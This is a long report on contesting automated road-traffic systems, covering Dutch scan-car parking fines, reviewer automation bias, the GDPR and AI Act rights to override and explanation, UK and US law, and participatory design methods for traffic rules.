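CJIB counted 248,020 fines for holding a phone while driving or cycling in 2025, up 50% from 165,408 the year before. Seat-belt fines rose 27%, from 26,281 to 33,360. These totals combine camera detections with officers' observations and do not include appeals. More cameras, more patrols or more phone use could each explain the rise in phone fines, and the figures do not measure how often cameras are wrong.

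For *Values?*, Donatz-Fest (2024) spent more than 120 hours observing people work with MONOcam, and also held informal conversations and three interviews. MONOcam's designers had taken many measures to protect public values, and Donatz-Fest considers it a good example of designing with values in mind. Yet in daily use, police staff renegotiated values that the designers thought they had secured. The findings led to improvements in the system.

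An ethnographer who sits beside the staff of one system for weeks can see how they handle doubtful images, including those that never lead to a fine. Appeals do not show this, because a driver who objects knows only about one photograph and one letter. However, an ethnography of one system cannot produce an error rate.

### A camera car that people could contest

Amsterdam's website gives drivers photographs and a form, but no way to discuss the decision. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink and colleagues imagined a fuller process and asked city staff what obstacles it would face. They hired a filmmaker to make a short film about a camera car that detects rubbish, inspired by a pilot project in Amsterdam. They revised the film after seven university colleagues graded a rough cut.

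In the film, which lasts just under two minutes, the car detects rubbish in the streets, and the system maps it and decides where to send the collection trucks. But people feel watched and avoid public places, and the system mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish. The model also becomes outdated, so trucks go to the wrong streets while rubbish piles up elsewhere.

To contest the system, the residents use an explanation to understand what it did, contact the city through a built-in channel, discuss their concern with a city representative, and then agree with the city on what to do. The city then paints the car's purpose on its side and discards personal data before transmission. A person checks the images before any truck sets out, and developers regularly update the model with new data.

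From May to September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed each by video call, typically for 30 to 45 minutes. They coded the transcripts and grouped the difficulties into 13 obstacles.

| Obstacle | What the civil servants described |
|---|---|
| Residents' knowledge | People may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision |
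| Channels | Callers need to reach a person who understands the system |
| Feedback to developers | The city has no way to use residents' corrections to retrain models |
| Unequal reporting | Affluent areas report more stray rubbish and get better service |
| Unrepresentative participation | The same confident people tend to take part |
| Democratic control | Politicians answer to voters but often cannot debate the technology |
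| Outside oversight | Many watchdogs act only after an incident |
| Settling disputes | Objections are stressful, can be costly, and still rely on paper mail |
| Fragmented organisation | Departments receive complaints but do not act on them adequately |
| Records and monitoring | Systems get too little monitoring and maintenance after the pilot stage |
| Officials' knowledge | Phone staff, lawyers and managers need to understand AI |
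| Contracts | Changing a supplier's system may have to wait for a new tender, typically every three years |
| Time and money | Talking to everyone in person would often take too many staff |

Some of these obstacles conflict. One official thought that if ten people made the same complaint, the city should ask whether something was wrong. But others were wary of changing a system in response to individual reports, because people with more resources complain more. A city that set its priorities by the number of complaints could fix the problems of its richest districts first.

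The interviews are good evidence of what worries officials, but they do not test the four steps. Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, and only two in traffic, public space and parking. The officials gave first impressions of a film, and the researchers interviewed no residents. Rubbish collection is also an easier subject than fines, because residents and officials both want clean streets, while a driver who contests a fine wants the city to give up money.

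### Whether reviewers simply confirm the machine

Every municipality surveyed by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had a person check the software's result before a fine went out. Four did this entirely from an office, three sent someone to the street in doubtful cases, and two always sent someone. The authority warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume that the technology is nearly always right and to stop checking it carefully.

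The pace of the work makes this plausible. Employers set no time limit, but the study cites a report by the local broadcaster AT5 that inspectors judge dozens of images a minute. At 30 images a minute and four images per car, an inspector would spend eight seconds on each car.

Inspectors can also make the same mistake as the software because they are looking at the same picture. If the software misread one plate in 1,000 and inspectors missed one in ten of those errors, only one misreading in 10,000 plates would get through. But if a dent makes an 8 look like a 3 to both, the second reading adds almost nothing. Amsterdam's register entry lists this as the system's main risk. A check that doesn't rely on rereading the plate works better. One supplier shows inspectors the make and colour registered for the plate, so they can see when the car in the picture is a red Fiat but the plate, as read,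 belongs to a grey Volvo.

Reviewers of objections clearly do more than approve the original decision, since those in Amsterdam reversed 64% of the fines they reconsidered. Reviewers have the driver's account as well as the photographs. But most of those reversals forgave a driver's mistake, so they are better evidence of the city's leniency than of reviewers' ability to find the system's errors. Operators could measure that ability by adding photographs with known errors to inspectors' work and counting how many they catch.

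Reviewers may also lack independence. Six of the nine municipalities contracted out both the parking checks and the handling of objections, sometimes to the same company. Municipalities remain responsible for the result, but the authority found that some do not properly check whether the companies are operating within the law (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

*Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services* (2025) draws on design workshops in Amsterdam about what is lost when scan cars replace wardens. It argues that automation leaves too little room for ambiguity, context and people's accounts, and proposes speculative designs that restore some "human inefficiency", including real-time interaction. For example, a scan car might stop so that its driver could ask a florist what she was doing.

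The time this would take might be acceptable. One supplier's scan car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour, of which about 14 would get a fine at Amsterdam's rate. Spending a minute on each of those 14 would take roughly a quarter of the hour. Most drivers would be absent, but those who are loading or waiting for a passenger are usually close by, and their cases are the hardest to judge from photographs. However, these ideas come from workshops, and no city has tried them on its streets.

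### The burden on the person who gets the fine

A driver who gets a fine under the windscreen wiper usually learns of the problem the same day. Scan cars detect violations faster, but drivers find out later, by letter. If a scan car passes once a day and the letter takes six days, a resident whose permit has a clerical error can collect six fines before learning of the first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes someone who told the city about a new number plate, which the city failed to record properly. That person got nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. In such cases, people have to object to every fine.

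They may also have to pay while their objection is pending. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required this, although some changed the rule later in the year. Payment periods, where the survey recorded them, ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for an ordinary traffic fine. One large city may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay them all, plus €158 for the clamp, or the city tows the car away for another €461. With six fines at the usual maximum of €78.80, the total including towing would be about €1,090.

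The letters give people little help. None of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in them, and only one told people that they could see the photographs. Some people receive their letters only in an inbox on a government website. NOS found that these people were twice as likely to get a payment reminder, apparently because many did not know they had been fined.

Disabled drivers can be wrongly fined because their paper parking card belongs to a person and is not linked to a number plate by default. A warden can look for the card behind the windscreen, but an inspector may not be able to see it in a photograph. Drivers can now use an app to link their card to up to three plates. This should prevent many wrong fines, but only for people who can use the app or get help with it.

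Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024) argue in *The Right to Contestation* that people on low incomes or with insecure citizenship are less likely to challenge the government and may lack the financial confidence to go to court. Drivers in the Netherlands can at least use a free service that objects for them. People who do object are often unhappy with the experience. In a survey by Gemeente Amsterdam covering several kinds of objection, respondents rated the procedure 5.1 out of 10 on average, and those who won rated it only 6.8.

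### Better evidence, group complaints and published outcomes

The most direct improvement is to give reviewers evidence that the camera did not have. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends sending someone to the street more often. A warden can walk round a florist's van, see the open shop door and wait a minute. The reasoning is convincing, but the study does not compare wrong fines between cities that check on the street and those that check from an office, so it does not show how many errors a visit prevents or what each visit costs.

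Automatic limits on repeated fines, which the study calls circuit breakers, are cheaper. Five of the nine municipalities had one. The strictest stopped further fines after three in two weeks and had someone investigate. Under that limit, the driver with the new number plate would have received three fines before a person investigated. Another city allowed five a day, which could mean 15 fines in three days, probably before the first letter arrived. A strict limit may benefit someone who deliberately doesn't pay, but only until the investigation ends.

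Cities could also suspend payment whenever someone objects, so that people would not have to pay while the city considers whether it was wrong. This would not prevent any errors, and it might encourage some pointless objections from people who want to delay paying.

Group complaints are useful when many fines have the same cause. If a faulty map marks an entire street as a paid parking zone, one investigation should be enough to cancel every fine there, including those that nobody contested. News reports listed by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens show that cities can correct errors in bulk. Noordwijk refunded thousands of people after its scan car issued wrong fines, and Hoorn cancelled 100 fines.

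Wider evidence shows that acting together can work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the institutions behind them. Public-interest groups helped by coordinating related cases, filing class actions and running campaigns, which gave them a reach that individuals lacked. Institutions often responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain or making small concessions to gain time. Many successes were partial or reversible, so groups had to keep up the pressure after winning. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so the sample cannot show how often an ordinary group complaint succeeds.

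One large successful challenge concerned Australian welfare payments. The "Robodebt" system sent people debt notices based on averaged income data, often without checking what they had earned in the relevant period. According to Collins and colleagues, a class action followed in 2019, and the government announced that it would begin automatic repayments in 2020. A joint lawsuit might also be justified for thousands of parking fines with the same cause, although a single fine is too small to justify one.

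People outside the city government need to know why the city cancels fines to find causes that many cases share. Without Amsterdam's breakdown of reasons, the 64% reversal rate would seem to show that the cameras are unreliable. A city could publish the same breakdown by street and by type of driver, which would reveal a confusing sign or a problem with disabled parking cards. Developers and policy-makers could then correct the cause.

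Published appeals still leave out everyone who paid without objecting. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests that cities investigate a sample of uncontested fines. If Amsterdam checked 1,000 at random and found 50 wrong ones, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Across some 612,000 uncontested fines a year, that would be roughly 31,000 fines that should be refunded.

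## Legal rights to an override, an explanation and human review

Drivers in Amsterdam can object to a parking fine because Dutch law lets people challenge a tax demand, whether software or a warden on foot found the car. European law adds rights against decisions that software makes. Three cases can be used to examine how much these rights add for road users. In the first, a man who walks with a cane needs 20 seconds to cross, but the green light lasts 12. In the second, contractors find that the street where they parked their van has closed to traffic until nine. In the third, a florist gets a parking fine while unloading.

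### The conditions of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In practice there is a fourth condition, that the processing involves personal data, because the GDPR covers only such data.

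| Condition | Green light too short | Street closed to vans | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Not from a button or a road sensor | Not from a weather forecast | Yes, the number plate leads to the owner |
| A decision | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Solely automated | Usually | Yes, if no official checks it | Disputed, because an inspector sees the photographs |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Arguable | Yes, driving becomes illegal | Yes, the owner owes money |

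The first condition rules out most traffic lights. A system that relies on crossing buttons and road sensors holds no information about the man with the cane, so Article 22 does not apply even if the lights serve him badly every day. The leisure street also fails this condition, because a forecast of 23°C contains no information about the contractors.

Article 22 does not cover the general rule, but it could cover an automated refusal to make an exception. If the man sends his walking speed through an app like PedPal, tied to a registered account, the system has data about him and may refuse him in particular. The same applies to the contractors if their request is linked to the van's number plate. The man's data would probably also reveal a disability, and an automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest.

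A refused request would probably count as a decision, since the Court reads that word broadly and the regulation's preamble extends it to "a measure". Whether the effect is significant enough is harder to judge. Waiting for the next green is a nuisance, but if the light never lasts long enough, the man cannot use the crossing at all. A judge might think the contractors' lost evening too minor, even though driving out would be illegal. SCHUFA concerned a loan, so it gives little guidance on either case.

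Fines for criminal offences can come under a separate EU directive on police data. It has a similar rule on automated decisions, but the only safeguard it specifically guarantees is human intervention.

### A human who follows the machine

The florist's fine meets every condition, except possibly the one that the decision be fully automated. An inspector looked at the photographs before the fine went out, so the city can argue that a person made the decision.

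A road user could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself the automated decision, because banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was poor. Otherwise, the court reasoned, only the bank would have to explain the score, and it lacked the information to do so.

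The florist could likewise argue that the software made the real decision when it matched her plate against the parking register, and that the inspector only passed it on. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 partly support her, because they require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". But a high rate of agreement would not prove her case, because if inspectors confirm 99 matches in 100, they may be approving everything, or 99 drivers may not have paid. She would need evidence of how carefully the inspectors check. The comparison is also imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a city and its parking contractor act for the same authority.

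If she wins this point, the operator needs an exception to Article 22. The Court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so an operator can break it even if nobody complains. The three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A city cannot get explicit consent from everyone who parks, so it needs a law. In the Netherlands, Article 40 of the act that implements the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, provided they do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's traits or predict their behaviour. Comparing a plate with a list of payments is probably not profiling.

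The florist would then have three rights: to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 explicitly lists these rights only for decisions necessary for a contract or based on consent, but the Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. This matters on roads because the operator is usually a public body acting under a law.

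The three rights apply only after the system has made a decision, so none of them lets a road user override it as it happens. The person who reviews the decision may also confirm it. The GDPR gives an operator up to a month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two months. That delay is tolerable for someone contesting a fine, but too long to help someone waiting at a crossing. If the florist won the argument about automation, she would mainly gain a human review, which the ordinary objection procedure already gives her.

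### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the scholars' dispute over whether people have a right to an explanation, though only for decisions that fall under Article 22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

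The Court decided that she had a right to learn the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. This right is meant to let people contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. An agency cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

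For the florist, an adequate explanation might be: "The camera read plate AB-123-C at 14:05. The register showed no payment or permit for that plate. A payment recorded by 14:10 would have prevented the fine." She could check each fact. But the last sentence is a harmless counterfactual of the kind Huang and Grote warned about. She would learn from it that she should pay sooner, but not that the city exempts people who are unloading, and she could win on that ground. The Court's standard covers how the system used her data, and a city could meet it without justifying its parking policy.

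Suppliers of traffic software often treat their methods as trade secrets, as the agency in Austria did. Austrian law generally denied access if it would expose a business secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that blanket rule. A company that invokes secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is better for road users than a supplier's outright refusal, though few people would go to court over a €78.80 fine.

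Anyone also has the right to get a copy of their personal data from an operator and have errors corrected, whether a person or a program made the decision. A driver whose permit the city linked to the wrong plate can use this right to find the mistake.

### The AI Act and the traffic light

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not a system uses personal data, so it could apply to an ordinary traffic light, which Article 22 does not cover. It places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by area. Point 2 includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic.

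In July 2026, a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used solely to optimise performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

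An adaptive signal that minimises delay is hard to classify under these rules because its stated purpose is optimisation, but a bad failure could cause a crash. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a system that directly affects road safety, unlike software that only analyses traffic flow. A leisure-street system could also qualify, even though its purpose is to make room for outdoor seating, because reopening the road to vans an hour early could kill a child.

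A further test may exclude many cities. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is high-risk under point 2 only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as essential under a separate directive on resilience. That directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. The same software could therefore be high-risk on a national road network but not in a small town. The guidelines do not require anyone to disclose which organisations are critical, so a pedestrian might be unable to find out whether the Act's strict duties apply to a particular traffic light. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the result "a narrow gateway". The test may become broader, because the guidelines are a draft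 from May 2026, two months before the new definition.

Under the draft guidelines, number-plate recognition used to locate a vehicle does not count as biometric identification, so the parking camera that led to the florist's fine is not high-risk on that ground.

### Who may override, and who gets an explanation

If the light at the man's crossing is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires its makers to design it so that people can oversee it. They must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to stop it safely. But Article 14 gives these powers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system chooses these people and must ensure that they have the training and authority for the task. At a junction, they are the traffic department's staff. Article 14 gives the man with the cane no power to override the light and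 doesn't require staff to answer him. Alfrink's 2022 framework also separates human controllers from the people a decision affects.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system harms them. It covers the systems in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which includes road traffic. The right therefore does not apply to the traffic light, whether or not the light is high-risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, with the same exception.

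If the man thinks someone has broken the Act, he can still complain under Article 85 to the authority that supervises it. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it does not have to change his light.

Lawmakers probably left out infrastructure because most of its failures, such as a power cut, affect everyone at once and involve no decision about an individual. That reasoning applies better to a gas pipeline than to a junction, where the system repeatedly decides who goes first.

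Even the duties in Article 14 will not apply to high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026, but did not amend Article 14 or Article 86. The rules will not apply to a system already in use by the new date unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation. An adaptive signal that a city installs in 2026 may therefore run for almost four years before the city has to meet the Act's standards for oversight.

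### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rule on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Most significant automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. Organisations can make them on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

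The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. In Britain, an app that used a pedestrian's disability to set a crossing time could therefore face tighter rules than a camera system that fined a driver.

The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Judging whether involvement was meaningful requires considering how far the decision relied on profiling, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, an unofficial copy of the provision. This wording supports the florist's argument about the hurried inspector better than the EU text does, although profiling would matter little in a parking case. British courts may take account of SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but neither binds them.

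The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, with a closer study of North Carolina. It distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who is not notified must rely on the agency's managers to enforce the duty.

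Such protections can also disappear quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. An appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that software was involved. However, Gaikwad and colleagues looked for rights specific to AI, so their findings do not rule out that an American driver could fight a camera fine under general traffic or administrative law.

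### Objecting to the order that closes a street

The contractors and the couple with the baby have a better chance under the law on traffic orders, which applies whether software or a person closes the street.

In England, a council that wants to permanently restrict driving in a street normally needs a traffic regulation order. Under procedure rules from 1996, it must publish the proposal and allow at least 21 days for objections. Anyone may object, without having to show that the council used their data or that a computer was involved. The council must consider every objection before it makes the order, and must give its reasons to any objector it does not satisfy. Someone who thinks the order is unlawful then has six weeks to challenge it in the High Court.

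People can use this procedure to challenge whether the rule is a good one, which Article 22 and the AI Act do not cover. The couple could argue that the street should return to normal at seven, and the council would have to reply, though it need not agree. The High Court would examine only whether the order was lawful. In the Netherlands, lasting restrictions generally require a traffic decree, and people whose interests the decree directly affects have six weeks to object.

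An experimental order suits a changing rule even better. An English council can try out a restriction for up to 18 months before deciding whether to make it permanent. It takes objections during the first six months, so residents can base them on noise they have already heard.

A dynamic rule raises a problem that the procedure was not written for. If the order lets the system close the street whenever it predicts a benefit, objectors have little specific to challenge, and a court might doubt that the council had decided anything. A city that wants its orders to be contestable should therefore put the triggers and limits in the order. If the order states, for example, that the street closes on dry days above 20°C, people can object to that threshold and later check whether the system kept to it.

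Road users have less say over short closures for roadworks or events, because English councils must give notice of these but do not have to invite formal objections. Objecting would also be too slow to help contractors whose van is shut inside a closure that night. They depend on an exemption in the order, such as one for vehicles already inside, and would need to ask for it when the council publishes the draft.

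### Disability law at the crossing

A council can change how long a light stays green without making a traffic order, so the man with the cane has no order to object to. His strongest claim is under disability law.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments when their usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so a council should consider slow walkers before one of them complains. The duty could cover a green light timed for people who walk at 1.2 metres per second, whether an AI system or a mechanical timer sets it, and whether or not anyone has collected data about the pedestrian. A disabled pedestrian can sue in the county court, which can award damages and order the council to act.

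The argument would be about what is reasonable. Suppose the light has 40 cycles an hour. Adding eight seconds to every cycle would take more than five minutes an hour from other traffic, and the council might point to delayed buses. Adding them only on request, perhaps three times an hour, would take 24 seconds, which would be much harder to call unreasonable. Disability law can therefore give someone a practical case for an override while the system is in use, which neither Article 22 nor Article 14 does.

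It has limits too, because the man has to show that he is disabled in the legal sense, which excludes a pedestrian who is merely old or carrying a toddler. He also has to bring the claim himself, at some cost and risk.

A group can achieve more than an individual. In *American Council of the Blind of New York v. City of New York*, a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the city had broken disability law because more than 95% of its signalled junctions gave blind pedestrians no audible or tactile information. In 2021 the judge ordered the city to equip at least 9,000 junctions within ten years. The case concerned information rather than the length of the green, but the blind volunteers in Pittsburgh also seemed to gain most from information. The plaintiffs had to show who could not use the crossings, but did not need to know how any signal's software worked.

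## How affected people shape the system at design time

A court can order a city to change its crossings, as one did in New York, but engineers usually decide how the new ones will work while they are building or revising the system. At a school crossing, for example, they have to set a green light long enough that children don't need to run but short enough that buses don't queue. Affected road users can take part at that stage, and what they win also helps people who would never press a button or write a letter.

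### From a value to a green light

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, on whose work Geiser draws, divides the task into two steps, in which people first agree what a value means in a particular place and then make it specific enough to build. A "value hierarchy" records the result, with the value at the top, norms (aims that serve the value) below it, and requirements that a designer can check at the bottom. Each item serves the one above it, so anyone who dislikes a requirement can see what it is for.

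Suppose parents, pupils and engineers are revising the adaptive signal outside a primary school, and they choose children's safety as their most important value. Cars already move slowly past the school at half past eight, so speed isn't the main danger. The pupils explain that the light changes when they are halfway across, and that older children get tired of waiting and run across on red. The group therefore defines safety on this street as being able to cross without hurrying or guessing. On an industrial estate, the same value might mean keeping children away from reversing lorries.

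The road is 12 metres wide. A seven-year-old who walks at 0.9 metres per second needs 12 / 0.9 = 13.3 seconds to cross, plus about three seconds to step off the kerb. The group rounds the total of about 16.3 seconds up to 17.

| Layer | Result for this street |
|---|---|
| Value | Children's safety |
| Meaning here | A seven-year-old can cross without hurrying or guessing |
| Norms | Enough time to cross, and no wait so long that children run |
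| Requirements, 8:15 to 8:45 on school days | A green of at least 17 seconds and a wait of at most 40 |

These requirements can't be deduced from "safety" alone. A fence along the kerb would also protect the children, but it would cut off their route to school. This is why Van de Poel regards the choice of requirements as a value judgement. The hierarchy gives people specific requirements to argue about, and the 40 seconds is the easiest number to dispute. An engineer might want 60, and the group can defend 40 only by watching how long children wait before they run.

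The engineers then build the requirements into the software, either as fixed limits or as terms in the score that the system tries to maximise. The group should ask which method they used, because a fixed limit applies regardless of how many cars are waiting, but a long enough queue can outweigh safety if safety is only one term in the score.

Testing starts with recorded traffic and continues at the crossing, where a teacher notices a mistake. Her class of 30 walks in 15 rows of two. If the rows set off a second apart, the last one leaves 14 seconds after the first, and the class needs 3 + 14 + 13.3 = 30.3 seconds. A 31-second green in every cycle would delay buses all morning to serve one or two class outings. The group keeps the 17-second green and adds a button to the design so that a teacher can override the system in use by requesting 31 seconds.

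The operator deploys the new timings for a trial month and gives them a version number, so that it can match any later complaint to the rule in force at the time. Monitoring has to cover both the requirement, that every green lasts 17 seconds, and the value behind it, the children's safety. The signal's log is enough to check the requirement, but injuries are too rare to show quickly whether the children are safer. If one child is hurt there every five years on average, the chance of a year with no injuries is e^(−1/5), or 82%, even if the new timings have no effect. Counting the children who are still in the road when the green ends gives an answer within weeks. If every green lasts 17 seconds and one child in 20 is still in the road when it ends, the software is working as specified and the group needs a better requirement.

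People disagree about which of these steps should involve the public. Geiser interviewed ten experts, including members of the Code the Streets team at the city of Amsterdam. Two team members thought the city should set the values and residents could help work out what those values meant in each neighbourhood. A third suggested that residents might also decide which values came first. At the school, if the city had already ranked traffic flow first, the parents could only have discussed what good traffic flow looked like.

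### Testing the map and the exhibition

Geiser tested the system map and a separate exhibition with different groups. Three municipal staff discussed the map in a 90-minute video call. They had received the poster two days earlier, but some had only glanced at it, and one left before the questions about its usefulness.

They liked the map's content, and one called civic participation "the holy grail". But the wording about interventions puzzled them, and they struggled with the step in which people design the participation process itself. After Geiser gave examples, they began explaining parts of the map to each other. They thought the map could start discussions within the team, but one told the map's designer "you are way ahead of the things we are working on right now".

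One of the three doubted that AI should set road rules at all. AI could instead propose several rules for a civil servant to choose from. This is practical on a leisure street, because the rule lasts for an afternoon and an official could deal with dozens of streets in a morning. It would also give residents a named person to complain to. At an adaptive signal there is no time for an official to choose, so people would have to set the limits in advance and let the software work within them.

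The same person asked about the map, "Who says it works this way?" Geiser had based the map mostly on published theory, and the call tested whether city staff agreed with it. Only a trial could show whether the process would produce fairer streets.

Visitors to the exhibition put on a blazer and played civil servants. They read cards on which nine fictional people said how they wanted to use the roads, then ranked four goals: mental and physical wellbeing, sustainable development, social cohesion and economic opportunity. When they pressed a large "save update" button, a light ran along a cable, through a black box that stood for the AI, to a road sign. The sign and a projected picture of an Amsterdam street then changed. Geiser controlled these effects by hand.

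Seven people with design backgrounds took part in the formal test, two of whom had already helped with the project. They took on the role easily, found the system plausible and wanted to see someone try it. But four overlooked the AI entirely and believed they had set the road rules themselves. One said, "AI isn't doing anything", though Geiser reconstructed the wording from notes.

The remark was fair, because the box made no choices of its own. Only a visitor's top two goals counted, which left 4 × 3 = 12 possible rankings, and a given ranking always produced the same rule. One visitor suggested keeping the goals fixed and letting the rules vary, so that people could see the software choose between different ways of meeting the goals.

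Residents who rank goals for a real system could make the same mistake with worse results. If they put wellbeing first, the system might close their street for a dance class or keep it quiet for people who need to sleep, since both would serve that goal. Whoever wrote the requirements would have made that choice for them, so residents need to see and discuss the requirements as well as the goals.

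The exhibition got people talking about fairness. Three visitors concluded that ranking the goals by majority vote could lead to bad outcomes, and three wanted ground rules about what people could do in certain streets. Two thought the civil servant was too remote from the people on the cards and should deliberate with them. Seven designers don't represent a whole city, but officials face the same problems in practice.

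### Choosing within a budget

The exhibition borrowed its central idea from Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a method that puts thousands of people in the position of a policymaker. Online, each participant sees a list of possible policies, the costs and effects of each, and a budget too small to pay for all of them. Participants choose a set and explain their choice. Because they have to give something up, their answers contain more information than answers to a poll in which everyone can favour everything.

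The method is a response to cost-benefit analysis, which governments commonly use to compare transport projects. Cost-benefit analysis bases its values on what people do as private consumers, such as how much they pay to get home sooner. But a driver who pays to save ten minutes might still want the city to spend money on a safe crossing. Cost-benefit studies also tend to apply standard prices everywhere, so they can leave out what is particular to one street.

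The Amsterdam region's transport authority tried participatory value evaluation (PVE) with 2,498 residents. They had €100 million to divide among 16 transport projects that would together have cost about €400 million. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) found that projects that improved safety or helped cyclists and pedestrians had the highest social value, while projects to shorten car journeys had less.

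The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from the same authority five years later. *How the Transport Authority for the Amsterdam region directly involves citizens* (Winnips, 2024) presents "wellbeing weights" for judging mobility projects. Each effect of a project has a coefficient, and so does its cost, which the method converts into a one-off tax per household. A project costing €40 million comes to €47.80 per household. At a coefficient of −0.053 per euro, this cost lowers the project's score by 47.80 × 0.053 = 2.5 points, which its benefits have to offset.

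Citizens' priorities had therefore reached the tools that officials use, though this is a weaker effect than a new crossing built because residents asked for it. Winnips asked the audience how to use the results when evaluating specific projects, so the link to actual decisions was still under discussion.

PVE results also depend on where participants live. *Analyzing citizens' views on new spatial-infrastructure projects* uses the data from the Amsterdam experiment and finds that people preferred a larger number of cheap projects and were more likely to choose projects in their own area. They may choose local projects because they know which junctions near their home are dangerous, rather than out of selfishness. But if a district has twice as many participants as its neighbour, its junction will tend to win even when the neighbour's is equally dangerous.

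For dynamic road rules, the scarce resource could be time. A city might give residents 40 hours of a street's week to divide between play, deliveries, parking and quiet, and show how each choice would affect the others. This would be a good way to find out what people value, but a poor way to discover options that nobody had listed. The couple with the newborn baby want the leisure street to close at seven, but if officials offer only nine o'clock or no leisure street at all, the couple can say so only in the comments. Some versions of PVE let participants raise the budget through a higher tax, or delegate their choice to an expert or to fellow citizens, but officials still decide which options to list.

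Smaller places have also used participatory value evaluation (PVE). *The Participatory Value Evaluation Method in Urban Mobility* compares its use for a street-level issue in the Dutch town of Gouda with three cases that used other forms of participation. Based on documents and interviews, it concludes that PVE better achieved the policymakers' goals and made participants feel more heard. However, other differences between the four cases may explain these results, and people can feel heard without changing the council's plans.

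### What designers leave out

If a rule turns out badly two years after a one-off budget exercise, correcting it requires complaints to reach the people who write the policy and the software. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) presents an infographic of how this could work. The operator collects disputes in an archive, where software searches them for patterns. When certain conditions are met, the software alerts a human reviewer, who decides what to do and can send a report to policymakers and developers. Citizens can also take part directly in making the policy or developing the system.

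The researchers tried out the infographic with 18 practitioners in five workshops at Dutch design agencies. Participants sketched for about 40 minutes and produced ten concepts for making an Amsterdam pilot system more contestable. The system scored reports of illegal holiday lets to help officials decide which homes to investigate. In the table, "partly" means that a concept referred to the feature only once or twice.

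| Feature of the infographic | Fully present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for human intervention | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tools for public scrutiny | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Explanations | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Interactive controls | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Participation in developing the system | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Participation in making policy | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Monitoring of disputes for patterns | 0 | 2 | 8 |

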